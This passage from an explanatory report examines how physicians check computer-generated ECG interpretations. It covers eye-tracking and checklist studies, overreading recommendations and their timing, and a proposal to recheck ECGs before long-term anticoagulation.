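The marks clearly directed the physicians' eyes, but the 10-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Physicians who looked longer at the relevant segments were not more accurate, which suggests that many could find the segments but had trouble interpreting them. Only the written diagnosis produced a gain that was unlikely to be due to chance, and 14 of the 23 physicians preferred it.

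All the marks and diagnoses in the experiment were right, so it does not show whether marks are safer when the software errs. A misplaced mark can draw attention away from the real abnormality, although it gives the physician no false diagnosis to copy. Many participants found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. One of the British clinicians feared that if software drew attention to one thing, "you'd be necessarily neglecting another area". The mammography software described earlier, which marks suspicious areas, misled some readers.

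Physicians in Würzburg scored only 80% even though the diagnosis they were shown was always right. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was very good but not perfect, and some apparently rejected correct answers because they could not find the evidence on the tracing. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that combining the diagnosis with the marks might help. They also suggest showing support only on request, which the British clinicians also liked. But a physician who is confident and wrong has no reason to request it, and in Brno confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

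### Checklists

A physician uses a checklist after reaching a diagnosis. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 cardiology residents interpreted 12 difficult ECGs and then checked each interpretation. For half of the ECGs, the instructions were only to check the interpretation silently. For the other half, the instructions listed six things to identify: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischemia and intervals.

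In a study by Sibbald and colleagues, residents made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG. When they checked their readings, they corrected 0.27 errors per ECG (about 18%) with a checklist and 0.04 (about 3%) without one. Eye tracking showed that with the checklist they looked at more of the leads and examined each one more closely. Checking an ECG took 32 seconds with the checklist and 21 without, so each additional corrected error took about 48 seconds. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time alone might explain the benefit.

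A checklist would be worth the small effort if it also helped physicians catch computer errors, but the residents who used it were checking their own readings and had no computer text. A physician who has accepted "atrial fibrillation" from the printout could tick off "rhythm" without looking for P waves. A checklist designed for computer errors might name the evidence to look for, such as P waves before the QRS complexes when the printout reports atrial fibrillation. Physicians should also have the tracing in front of them when they use the checklist. In an earlier experiment on heart examinations, a checklist helped only those who could examine the simulated patient again, not those who worked from memory.

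### Overreading and its timing

Professional bodies rely mainly on physicians to check the computer's reading. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement by three American heart societies, calls the computer reading an adjunct and states that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". The European review *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* also calls overreading by an experienced reader essential, though this is an opinion and not an official requirement. The Japanese task force wants expert physicians to do the overreading.

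The American recommendation requires review by a physician, who need not be a cardiologist, and sets no deadline. An ordering physician who glances at the printout and agrees with it could arguably meet this requirement.

How many ECGs an expert must overread to make one correction depends on the patients. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians in Los Angeles changed nearly one report in three, though some changes only affected the wording. At Japanese medical check-ups, Katoh and colleagues found 1,108 inappropriate readings among 50,000 (2.2%), so an expert would read about 45 tracings to find one. False diagnoses of heart attack made up 29% of these errors. Overreaders also miss errors. The cardiologists in Anh's study corrected only 72% of false atrial fibrillation readings. Hiding the computer's text from the overreader might raise that figure, but it would slow the people who read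 the most ECGs.

Even perfect overreading usually comes too late for a heart attack, because it may take a day, while guidelines allow 10 minutes for reading the ECG and two hours for opening the artery. A cardiologist who finds a missed STEMI the next morning can still call the patient back, but much of the heart muscle may already have died. The ordering physician, or a specialist reading the tracing remotely, therefore has to check the computer's reading while the patient waits.

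Some errors can be prevented earlier, when the recording is made. Kligfield and colleagues recommend that machines warn the person making the recording about swapped electrodes in time to correct them, and that staff be retrained regularly in electrode placement. They cite evidence that misplaced chest electrodes can change the computer's diagnosis in up to 6% of recordings. Repeating the recording takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a false diagnosis later.

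### Rechecking before long-term anticoagulation

A false reading of atrial fibrillation leaves more time for correction. At the bleeding rates that Lindow and colleagues cite, the risk of a major bleed during a week on an anticoagulant is about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,800. The danger comes from taking the drug for years without needing it. A physician can therefore start treatment at once, to protect patients who do have atrial fibrillation from stroke, and have a specialist check the ECG within days. If the first prescription lasts 14 to 30 days, its end is a natural deadline for that check.

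In Sweden, physicians refer every patient who starts an anticoagulant to an anticoagulation service. Lindow and colleagues propose making that service responsible for having physicians highly skilled in interpretation overread the ECG. Nobody has tested the proposal, but their data allow a rough estimate of its effect. In six months, 12 patients in the region started an anticoagulant because of a false reading. If the overreaders caught 72% of these errors, as in Anh's study, they would catch about nine. Some of the 12 eventually got a correct diagnosis, but an early check could have shortened their unnecessary treatment.

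The workload would be small. The software printed atrial fibrillation or flutter for 988 patients in those six months, or about 38 a week in a region of 200,000 people. If the service reread all of these ECGs, it would prevent one mistaken course of treatment for about every 110 tracings. The actual number of tracings reread per mistake prevented would be lower, because many of the patients probably had a known diagnosis and were not starting a new drug.

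The service would need the original tracing, since a later ECG in sinus rhythm does not disprove the diagnosis. The Swedish region's central storage makes the tracing easy to retrieve, but a clinic that keeps paper printouts would have to send a copy with the referral.

The check would also reach only patients who start an anticoagulant. Accepted false readings did not lead most of the Swedish patients to start one, but these patients could keep the wrong diagnosis in their records. If the computer and the physician both missed a patient's atrial fibrillation, the patient would never be referred to the service.
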